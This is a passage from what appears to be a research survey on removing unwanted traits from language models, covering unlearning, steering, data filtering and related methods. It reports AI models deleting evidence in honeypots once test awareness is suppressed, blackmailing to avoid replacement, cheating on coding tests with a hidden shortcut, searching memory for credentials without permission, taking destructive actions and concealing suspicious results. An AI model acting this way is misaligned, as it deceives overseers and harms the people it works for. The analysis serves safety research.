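| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
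| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| MMLU exam | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

Mistral lost 61% of its refusal score in safety, the targeted area, and 85% in cybersecurity, which wasn't targeted. This may be because the safety prompts were more varied. The cybersecurity prompts came from a benchmark of requests for help with attacks, while the safety prompts came from four general collections of harmful requests. Unlearning refusals to the mixed safety prompts may teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests of any kind. The damage would then spread even if refusals in one area didn't depend on refusals in another.

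Retained refusals largely restored Mistral's cybersecurity score. On bias, Mistral regained only 17 of the 57 points it had lost, and Qwen regained 8 of 38, so the researchers' conclusion that retained refusals can largely restore what was lost does not hold for bias.

They also fine-tuned the same models on answers that complied with the safety requests. Refusals fell in much the same areas, so negative preference optimization did not cause the spread. But when they added refusals from other areas to this fine-tuning, Mistral scored only 27.7 on safety, compared with 96 on bias and 99 on cybersecurity. A model can therefore refuse requests about bias while answering most of those about safety. This is evidence against a strict dependence, although the added examples may have taught the model a new way to refuse. Fine-tuning with the added refusals also lowered exam scores, by 3 points for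 Mistral and almost 9 for Qwen, whose bias score reached only 85.

Mushtaq and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the original models. They used 200 prompts per area to compute a direction representing that area in an early layer's activations, then measured how closely prompts from other areas aligned with it. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with every other area. The lost refusals followed roughly the same pattern. This is only an informal correlation, since it covers two targets and one layer. Toxicity fits the pattern poorly, because Mistral kept nearly all its refusals in that area.

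Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that unlearning harmful answers made Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous far more often. Unlearning safety refusals cut Qwen's score on the same kind of question from 51.5 to 10.5. These results might suggest that a model has a single general willingness to refuse, which training turns up or down, but they don't establish it.

Mistral fits that pattern less well. After unlearning, it refused less often but also less accurately. Its score on the harmless questions fell only from 42 to 34.5, so it refused them more often than requests for help with cyberattacks.

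### When a model suspects a test

A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in it as it would in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often noticed something wrong with the scenario. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, a program that plays out risky situations with the model, Claude objected to the setup or refused because the scenario seemed wrong. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that an early version was sometimes more honest when its reasoning mentioned a test, and couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

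Anthropic used steering to see what the model would do if it were less suspicious. Some of the directions Anthropic suppressed were features that respond to fake or suspicious content. Researchers computed others as the difference in activations between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

They then gave the model honeypots, invented situations that offer it a chance to do wrong. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. Emails mention an upcoming compliance scan and a maintenance window during which it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal reply had not mentioned a test, so an unstated suspicion that it was being tested may have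 been affecting its behavior.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | The older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

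Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features by the same amount. This reduced talk of testing less than the original suppression did and led to no misaligned actions. If each feature was tested on all 100 honeypots, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs, so even a rate of 4% or 5% would be hard to attribute to general disruption. However, the 9% rate is the worst result from several directions, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

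Suppressing awareness therefore seems to have caused some of the bad behavior, but the size of the effect varied greatly between tests. In the financial crimes test, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested and behaved well with or without the suppression, so its good conduct there must have come from something other than awareness of being tested.

It is also unclear exactly what the steering removed. A direction built to represent testing might also represent something about ethics. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behavior, but can't rule it out. The steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without first discussing the decision, although models that misbehave in these scenarios without steering usually discuss it first.

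### Reminder or pretense

One worry is that the model behaves well in order to pass the test. Anthropic points out that the results don't require this, because noticing a test could instead remind the model of its ethical principles. We can't tell which from the model's behavior alone, just as we can't tell from a car's speed whether the driver slowed down at a speed camera sign to avoid a fine or because the sign was a reminder of the limit.

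Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by suppressing awareness and adding a reminder of the principles to the prompt. If the model behaved well again, it would have needed the reminder more than the belief that someone was watching. Suppressing awareness would not create a new motive for harm in either case. In the longer conversations with the auditor, the model more often went along with harmful instructions and leading suggestions, but it didn't start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

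Even with awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as Anthropic's earlier models. If anything, the comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because Sonnet 4 kept any awareness it had, and Anthropic acknowledges that older models may have recognized tests and adjusted their behavior.

A version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training did worse. It mentioned tests less often, and suppressing its awareness of being tested sometimes led it to take more misaligned actions than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that the model improved during training partly because it learned to recognize tests and partly from independent causes.

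The researchers also ran the same earlier version 1,000 times on the honeypots without steering and looked at the runs in which it didn't mention a test. In those runs, activity in the awareness features predicted good behavior slightly better than chance. Awareness may therefore contribute to good behavior without steering, but most of the difference between good and bad runs had other causes.

### Later Claude models

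For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic suppressed three directions that represent awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. As a control, researchers used pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. They chose a strength just below the point where the model's output became strange.

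Misaligned behavior rose moderately, most clearly in the model's greater cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no conversation scored above 4 for deception on a scale from 1 to 10. The overall rate of misaligned behavior was still lower than in unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These experiments used an early version of the model, so the released one may differ.

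Suppressing awareness of being tested reportedly increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than its predecessors, but Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" from this awareness so far.

Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an analysis that translates a model's activations into plain language. In some conversations, an early version of the model internally treated the situation as a test without saying so, and behaved well. In others, it treated the situation as a fake one designed to check whether it would refuse, but complied anyway or took an unauthorized action. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of these conversations as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how common each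 pattern is.

The second pattern makes sense if a model reasons that harm in a simulation isn't real harm. Anthropic now measures how readily its models take dangerous actions after concluding that their situation isn't real, and found that Mythos 5.1 is much less prone to this than its predecessor, Mythos 5. So suppressing a model's awareness of being tested could remove a danger as well as a protection. Which effect is larger presumably depends on whether believing it is in a test makes the model more careful or leads it to conclude that its actions don't matter.

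Any protection that awareness of being tested provides would also operate mostly inside tests. In 465 records of Anthropic's own coding work with Mythos Preview, researchers found signs of this awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, so suppressing it in a model used for such work would remove very little. The main exception is a real situation that looks far-fetched, where Anthropic thinks a model that doubts the situation is safer than one that plays along. The more serious risk is that tests make the model look safer than it is.

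Researchers have come closer to showing that safety behavior depends on evaluation awareness than that it depends on refusal, because they altered evaluation awareness directly and compared the result with random alterations. But the dependence was partial, and it was absent in one set of tests.

### Toxic text and the recognition of harm

Developers often filter toxic text out of a model's training data. This may leave the model with a poor idea of what toxicity is, which could make it harder to control later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this possibility by adding toxic text on purpose. (They are a different group from the one that created RMU and WMDP.)

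They began with a very small network that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. They defined the entanglement of feature *i* as

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where **v**ᵢ is a direction of length 1 that represents the feature. This measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

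√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)),

which is √(8/44), or 0.43, for this network. Some entanglement was therefore unavoidable, but features that were rare in the training data had more of it than the rest. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell toward the average. If toxicity works the same way in a language model, a model that has seen little of it will have a direction for toxicity that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and steering against it will do more damage.

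They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on the same quantity of clean web text plus between 0% and 25% toxic text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The percentages are shares of the total training mix. More toxic text made the models steadily better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. It also helped a simple classifier detect toxicity from the models' internal activity, but the improvement averaged only about one percentage point, with larger gains in a few parts of the network.

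Finally, they steered the models away from toxicity. For the toxicity scores below, lower is better. The last column is the loss on ordinary text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting it.

| Model | ToxiGen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
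| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model. When both were weakly steered, it was less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. Li and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that this weakly steered model beat every alternative at reducing toxicity while keeping the lowest loss. Strong steering of the clean model did better on the second set of prompts, and weak steering of the clean model had a slightly lower loss.

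The fairest comparison is between settings that did similar damage to ordinary text. Medium steering with toxic data and strong steering with clean data both raised the loss to nearly 2.9. The toxic-data setting was much less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8), but the two were about equally toxic on the other prompts (14.3 against 13.3), so any advantage of toxic data there is uncertain.

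The advantage also depended on how the researchers reduced toxicity. When they trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, including 10% toxic data in pretraining cut the final toxicity scores from 38.9 to 27.5 on ToxiGen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on the other prompts. The toxic data made little difference when they fine-tuned on examples of good answers instead. Toxicity after steering rose again once the share of toxic data passed 10%.

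Deliberate attacks gave a weaker result. After strong steering, attackers' prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained on clean data and 38.5% of the time against the model trained with toxic data. With 200 attacks on each model, that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Must a model know a harm to avoid it?

The clean model's results count against the strong version of this claim. Steering cut that model's toxicity by more than half on both tests, even though it wasn't trained on 4chan data. The experiment shows that familiarity with toxicity made it easier to control, but not that control depended on that familiarity. It also can't show what would happen to a model with no exposure to toxic text, because even filtered web text contains some.

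Whether removing knowledge makes a model safer probably depends on the kind of harm. A model that has never learned to make a toxin can't explain how, so ignorance is an effective protection. But a model doesn't need secret knowledge to write something insulting, and it is less likely to stop itself if it can't recognize an insult. It is also less likely to catch insults when it has to judge other people's text.

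In one experiment on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that either suppressing or strengthening a feature that represents unsafe and risky code could prevent harm. The model had been searching a computer's memory for passwords and keys it had no permission to use. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider the search and did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature made the model recognize the task as unsafe and often refuse to continue.

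In some other situations, moderately strengthening such a feature made the bad action more likely, and only strengthening it further led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and the fact that it is bad, so weak activation brings the action to mind and strong activation makes the model stop. If so, a developer who weakened the feature without eliminating it could get either result, depending on how active it had been.

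### Frustration, paranoia and stopping to think

The same card contains an example of an unattractive trait that may help prevent damage. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. Researchers restarted each session just before the destructive step and steered the model with directions that represent emotions, though these directions don't establish that the model feels anything.

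Steering the model toward peaceful or relaxed states made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering it toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, which Anthropic found somewhat unexpected. In sessions without steering, the positive directions were likewise more active, and the negative ones less active, just before a destructive action than before a decision to stop and think.

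Training a model to be calm and cheerful might therefore make it more reckless. Frustration would have a hidden function if it caused the model to deliberate. The published figures compare strengthening each direction with suppressing it, so they don't show how much harm comes from suppression alone.

Steering toward traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" also made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, so the protection doesn't seem to require frustration or paranoia. A developer could probably suppress the unpleasant traits safely as long as something else still made the model deliberate before acting.

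## Suppressing the outward sign while the cause remains

An unwanted behavior can be useful because it alerts people that something is wrong. A model that writes "I give up!" after its tenth attempt at a puzzle is tiresome, but the outburst may lead a developer to discover that the puzzle has no solution. Late in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found negative emotional language in 3.6% of the training tasks it sampled. The main causes were repeated failure and reasoning that went in circles, and some of the tasks were broken.

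Symptoms can be useful in the same way. Someone with a fever knows to stay at home, and someone with a sore knee knows to rest it. Patients on the painkiller tanezumab may not have rested their sore joints. A symptom is only useful in this way if somebody notices it. If training removes only the model's outbursts, the broken task stays broken and the developer is less likely to find out.

### Desperation and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5

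The clearest evidence that a model's text can hide what drives its behavior comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and computed a direction for each emotion:

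**v** = (average activations for stories about this emotion) − (average activations across all the emotions).

The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as wording. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although only the number in the message changed. The directions also respond to the emotions of fictional characters, not just those of the assistant.

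The researchers then steered the model in two kinds of test. In the first, the model managed a company's email and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. This test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the test too often to attempt blackmail. In the second kind, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with steering at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations.

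| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with equally strong steering toward it.

The coding task in the table was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, with an impossible time limit for the longest list. When steered toward desperation, the model found that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sums. Its function checked whether the first ten numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, applied the formula to the whole list. It would give a wrong total, with no error message, for any list that broke the pattern later. The model's text stayed composed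 throughout. Steering away from calm produced much the same cheat, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

The calm text still explained the shortcut, so a careful reader could have caught the cheating without an emotional warning. That warning did appear in the blackmail test, where steering the model toward desperation made its reasoning frantic. The researchers also induced the desperation by steering, and a model that became desperate on its own during a task might be more likely to show it.

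### Training a model to stop expressing distress

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that training a model not to express emotions may leave the internal representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. They add that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty, much as training on insecure code can lead to harmful answers on other subjects. They infer this from their steering experiments and from earlier work on how training generalizes. Their results show that desperation can drive a model's behavior without appearing in its text, but they did not test whether training a model to hide emotions would cause this.

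In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) trained a model to express less distress. They first gave several models puzzles or questions and repeatedly rejected the answers. After eight rounds with impossible number puzzles, Google's Gemma-3-27B showed strong frustration in over 70% of conversations, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to such puzzles. Across all their tests, strongly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and scores in mathematics, science and general reasoning did not fall.

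Two checks suggest that the training changed more than Gemma's wording. The first was to repeat the training on only some of the network's layers. If the model had only learned to filter its words, changing the later layers, which are closest to the output, should have been enough. But training only from layer 40 onward barely helped, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training every layer.

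The second check measured how strongly activity in the middle layers pointed toward about 1,200 emotion words. By the end of the first turn in one frustrated conversation, the original model's anger score was 0.6 standard deviations above its normal level. The trained model's average scores for anger and sadness never exceeded 0.2. Both models read the same text, so calmer wording can't explain the difference.

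This is good evidence against concealment in Gemma, but it doesn't settle the question for other models. The second check would miss any state that the network represents in a form unrelated to emotion words. Soligo and colleagues also suggest that Gemma, whose distress often ended in gibberish, may be unable to manage what it reveals, and that a more capable model might be able to. The repair was also incomplete, since 38% of the trained model's continuations were still strongly frustrated when the researchers started it partway through an extremely frustrated reply. The training seems to have stopped most outbursts from starting without teaching the model to recover from one.

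Soligo and colleagues are especially wary of training against emotion in a model's visible reasoning, because this could remove a useful way to monitor the model without fixing the cause.

Anthropic looked for concealment in Mythos Preview by asking it 450 questions about its own situation, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Another language model scored the emotion in its answers, and these scores correlated only weakly or moderately with internal readings of emotion (0.18 to 0.46). The readings sometimes showed more negative emotion than the text did, but mostly when the model described an emotion without expressing it. Features related to hiding emotions were active in some answers, apparently because those answers discussed feigning contentment. Anthropic found no clear sign of concealment, but it did not compare versions of the model with and without training against emotional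 expression.

### Expressiveness lost by accident

Developers can also weaken an outward sign without meaning to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model was less emotive and less positive in behavioral tests than other recent Claude models, and that this was "not fully intentional". Anthropic had been trying to reduce harmful sycophancy, which can include emotional language.

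Steering Sonnet 4.5 toward the "happy", "loving" or "calm" directions made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, for example, the normal model politely disagreed, but the model steered toward "loving" called the paintings a "profound gift". These results suggest that training against such replies may also weaken those directions in conversations where warmth does no harm.

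Training a model against sycophancy may also make it colder. Sonnet 4.5 is only weak evidence of this because many other things changed during its training.

The change seems to have affected the model's internal activations as well as its wording. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained base model and found that post-training had made directions such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, and "brooding" and "gloomy" more active. The comparison covers everything Anthropic did after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of the work on sycophancy.

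The accident probably did not remove much of a warning. In 250,000 conversations from early testing, Sonnet 4.5 expressed happiness in 0.37%, about half the rate of other recent Claude models. It expressed distress, presumably the more useful sign of a problem, in 0.48%, about the same rate as the others.

Anthropic doesn't believe that expressiveness and safety trade off in general, and expects better training tools to give it more control over each. This is a judgment rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible, because a model can disagree with a user warmly and the steering results don't rule out training it to do so.

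### What the emotion might indicate

Desperation made cheating more likely, but in Anthropic's coding sessions with Mythos Preview, frustration and paranoia made destructive actions less likely. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the emotion directions may only be a rough proxy for how the model represents its situation. On this view, "desperate" is active when the model has run out of legitimate options, because people in that position write desperate text. The lack of options would then lead to the cheating, and the emotion would be a by-product.

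Peiris argues that if desperation drove the cheating, strengthening it should have made the model sound desperate. This argument isn't convincing, because a desperate person can act calmly, and the steered model did sound desperate in the blackmail test. A stronger example comes from a task in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Its desperation reading rose while it made honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its hope and satisfaction readings then rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof. These readings tracked whether the model had a way forward rather than whether its answer was right.

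On Peiris's account, emotional language could still be a useful sign, because it would show that the model was stuck. But making the model calmer might not change the situation that led it to cheat. The sign may also disappear before the final answer. In both the unprovable task and the list-adding task, desperation fell once the model had found a shortcut, so a developer who checked only the final answer would see a model that seemed content.

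Some misconduct may produce no emotional sign. In one episode, Mythos Preview widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in such episodes, but did not report the emotion readings. Peiris proposes checking them. If they were flat, monitoring the model's emotions would miss deliberate concealment.

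### When the sign isn't worth keeping

Some outward behaviors harm users directly. Soligo and colleagues cite reports of Google's Gemini deleting a user's whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Someone who wants help with a puzzle gains nothing from pages of despairing text, and a user with a delusion may be hurt by a model that warmly agrees. Developers can look for distress in their own tests, so there is little reason to leave it in the released product.

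A sign is also of little use if it is unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports from Anthropic's assessment that the model called its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time, and in 74% of cases said it might be answering positively only because of its training. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5's internal readings also shifted with the audience, showing more joy and less fear when the question came with an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team. Answers to questions about feelings are probably less informative than an unprompted outburst over a failed task, because asking the question encourages a particular kind of answer.

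An imperfect sign of a problem can still be useful if it appears more often when the problem is present. As an invented example, suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 coding sessions, and sounds frustrated in half of those sessions and 5% of the others. It then sounds frustrated in 545 sessions, 50 of which involve cheating. A reviewer who reads only the frustrated sessions finds cheating in about one of every eleven, compared with one in a hundred when choosing at random. If training removes the frustration but not the cheating, the reviewer loses that advantage. But if the model had sounded frustrated in 5% of sessions whether or not it cheated, removing the frustration would not have made cheating any harder to find.

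Developers can partly replace a lost outward sign by monitoring the model's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the emotion directions, so that a spike along the desperation direction triggers extra checks on the model's output. Most users see only the text, so a calmer model may be harder for them to judge.

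## Ways to remove a trait with less damage

Developers can limit collateral damage before, during or after training. Intervening earlier tends to remove more of the trait and for longer, but the developer has to know what is unwanted before the model exists. Many faults are discovered only after training, when the developer can either edit the model carefully or leave the trait alone.

### Leaving the material out

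Filtering the training data avoids the damage from unlearning, because there is nothing to unlearn. But the model may still be worse at subjects that the removed text would have helped it learn.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A word search cleared any document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which was about 92% of the text. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed what it classified as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged.

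Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the models rated each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general scores did not drop. Circuit Breaker, an unlearning method, did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

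The clearest advantage of filtering was that it lasted. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaker but had no effect on the filtered models.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a weakness in a model released to the public, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, so legitimate researchers would lose less.

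Filtering also seems to suit facts better than tendencies. Models that other groups trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack. Similarly, adding text from 4chan made toxicity easier to steer away. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from only a few documents. They also acknowledge that their filters discard a lot of text, with effects that standard tests might miss. Several large developers had said by then that they filter their data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how they judged success.

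### Confining knowledge to one part of the network

Data filtering depends on accurate labels, but an article about a famous epidemic may be labeled as history and still teach some virology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates such labeling mistakes. They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia.

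The training is the same as in Wybitul and colleagues' six Wikipedia models, where articles labeled as biology could change only a reserved part of every layer. Here that part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's feed-forward network. The program computed the gradient for each biology article, then set it to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. After training, the researchers removed the biology by setting the reserved weights to zero.

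Mislabeled biology text is mixed in with the other articles, most of which can change any weight. Even so, most of what the model learns from it ends up in the reserved part. The researchers showed this with a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Once the reserved part has begun to handle Spanish, new Spanish text mostly adjusts the weights there.

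The researchers measured the penalty as how much less computing an ordinary model would have needed to perform equally well. A penalty of 38% means the ordinary model could have stopped after 62% of its training. Negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and the three related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
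| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Both filters improved general knowledge because the models were trained with the same amount of computing on fewer subjects. Masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the related subjects than the stricter filter. But the simple filter removed almost as much biology and did far less harm to medicine, so masking is worth using mainly when it matters to remove the last few percent, as it might for weapons.

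The model with the 7% loss unlearned nothing and had slightly more training on the related subjects than the ordinary model, yet it was worse at them. Evidently, some knowledge of medicine comes from biology articles. By the classical standard for unlearning, a loss of that size isn't damage.

Masking also resisted retraining well. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover its biology knowledge after either masking or strict filtering, compared with 50 after representation misdirection.

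Developers could in principle get both a full and a reduced version of a model from one training run. With the settings above, though, even the full version had a penalty of 85% on biology. Looser settings lowered the penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved part then raised it to 88%. All of these models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well they predicted text, not what they could do with the knowledge.

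### Supplying the trait from outside

Fine-tuning data often contains an unwanted trait alongside something useful. If an outside source supplies that trait during training, the model's answers already match that part of the data. The error there is small, so gradient descent does little to build the trait into the weights. After training, the developer removes the outside source.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to remove a trait with less damage. They first trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. With that adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second one on data showing both that trait and a wanted one. They then discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

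In one of their nine tests, the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Such data can make a model give harmful answers on many subjects, but the researchers wanted it to learn only the French. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations rewritten to be flagrantly harmful. The final model kept answering in French and gave fewer harmful answers than one trained with inoculation prompting, an older method that instructs the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards.

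Preventative steering works in the same way, but instead of using an adapter, it steers the model toward the unwanted trait during training by adding a fixed direction to its activations. The steering stops when training ends. Ordinary steering away from a trait leaves the learned trait in place and has to continue for as long as the model runs.

An adapter can supply abilities that no instruction could bring out. In another test, the researchers trained a model on French written in a cipher it didn't know. With an adapter supplying the cipher, the model learned to speak ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French it saw in training was enciphered. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't follow an instruction to write in the unfamiliar cipher.

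Averaged over all nine tests, the plain adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but weakened the wanted ones more than prompting or preventative steering did. A version with adjustable strength kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted ones. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. When prompting was used, related instructions could later bring back an unwanted trait, even instructions not to show it. The plain adapter left fewer and weaker triggers of this kind.

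These pairs of traits are easy cases in that speaking French, for example, doesn't depend on giving reckless advice. The results therefore can't show what happens when the wanted trait depends on the unwanted one. The method also has to be applied before the model learns the trait, so a model that is already sycophantic needs a different method.

### Smaller edits to a finished model

The easiest precaution for a model that has already been trained is to improve the retain set. General web pages do little to preserve the model's knowledge of a subject such as virology, so a developer can first add harmless examples whose activations are close to those of the forget set.

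Adding such examples only partly repaired lost refusals and knowledge holes. Examples too close to the target can also teach the model the target again, as happened with representation misdirection, so it makes sense to retest for the target after every change to the retain set. Some nearby examples should be kept out of training and used as a test.

Developers can also edit fewer layers. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied where in the network an answer forms. They trained one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU's invented authors and another without 5% of the data. The second model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers, mostly by guessing ordinary wording. They then copied the current token's activations from one layer of the first model into the same layer of the second, and accuracy rose to 100%. The answer must therefore have been complete at that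 layer, and the later layers, which had never learned the facts, only had to turn it into words.

TULIP finds the earliest layer from which the target token stays the model's top choice. This layer varied a lot from one token to the next, whereas representation misdirection edits the same few layers for every token. TULIP then trains the activations at that layer to be at right angles to the direction that produces the token, changing only the layers up to that point. A retain term keeps the activations for other text the same in every layer.

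In the table, forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model can be told apart from one that never saw the data. Values above 0.05 mean the test found no clear difference. Utility measures how accurately the model still answers other questions, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% of data | Utility | Forget quality, 10% of data | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
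| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

TULIP did as much damage as representation misdirection but forgot much more. Negative preference optimization did poorly at 10%, although it forgot that much convincingly in the earlier study. The results may differ because that study used a different model and settings. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, TULIP's forget quality at 10% was only 0.16. Like other results on TOFU, Kim and colleagues' figures are weak evidence about real subjects.

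### Replacing the function first

More precise editing doesn't help when the trait itself is useful. The best-documented example in language models is the attention sink, a pattern in the network's internal computations that users never see.

In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. A head gives each token a score *x* and converts the scores into weights:

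weight of token *i* = e^(*x*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*x*ⱼ) over all the tokens).

The attention weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In many models, most of the weight then goes to the first token, whatever it is. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B.

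This looks like waste, and an engineer who wants to save memory might well drop the first tokens of a long text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step.

| Model | First four tokens kept | First four tokens dropped |
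|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6 | 3,360 |
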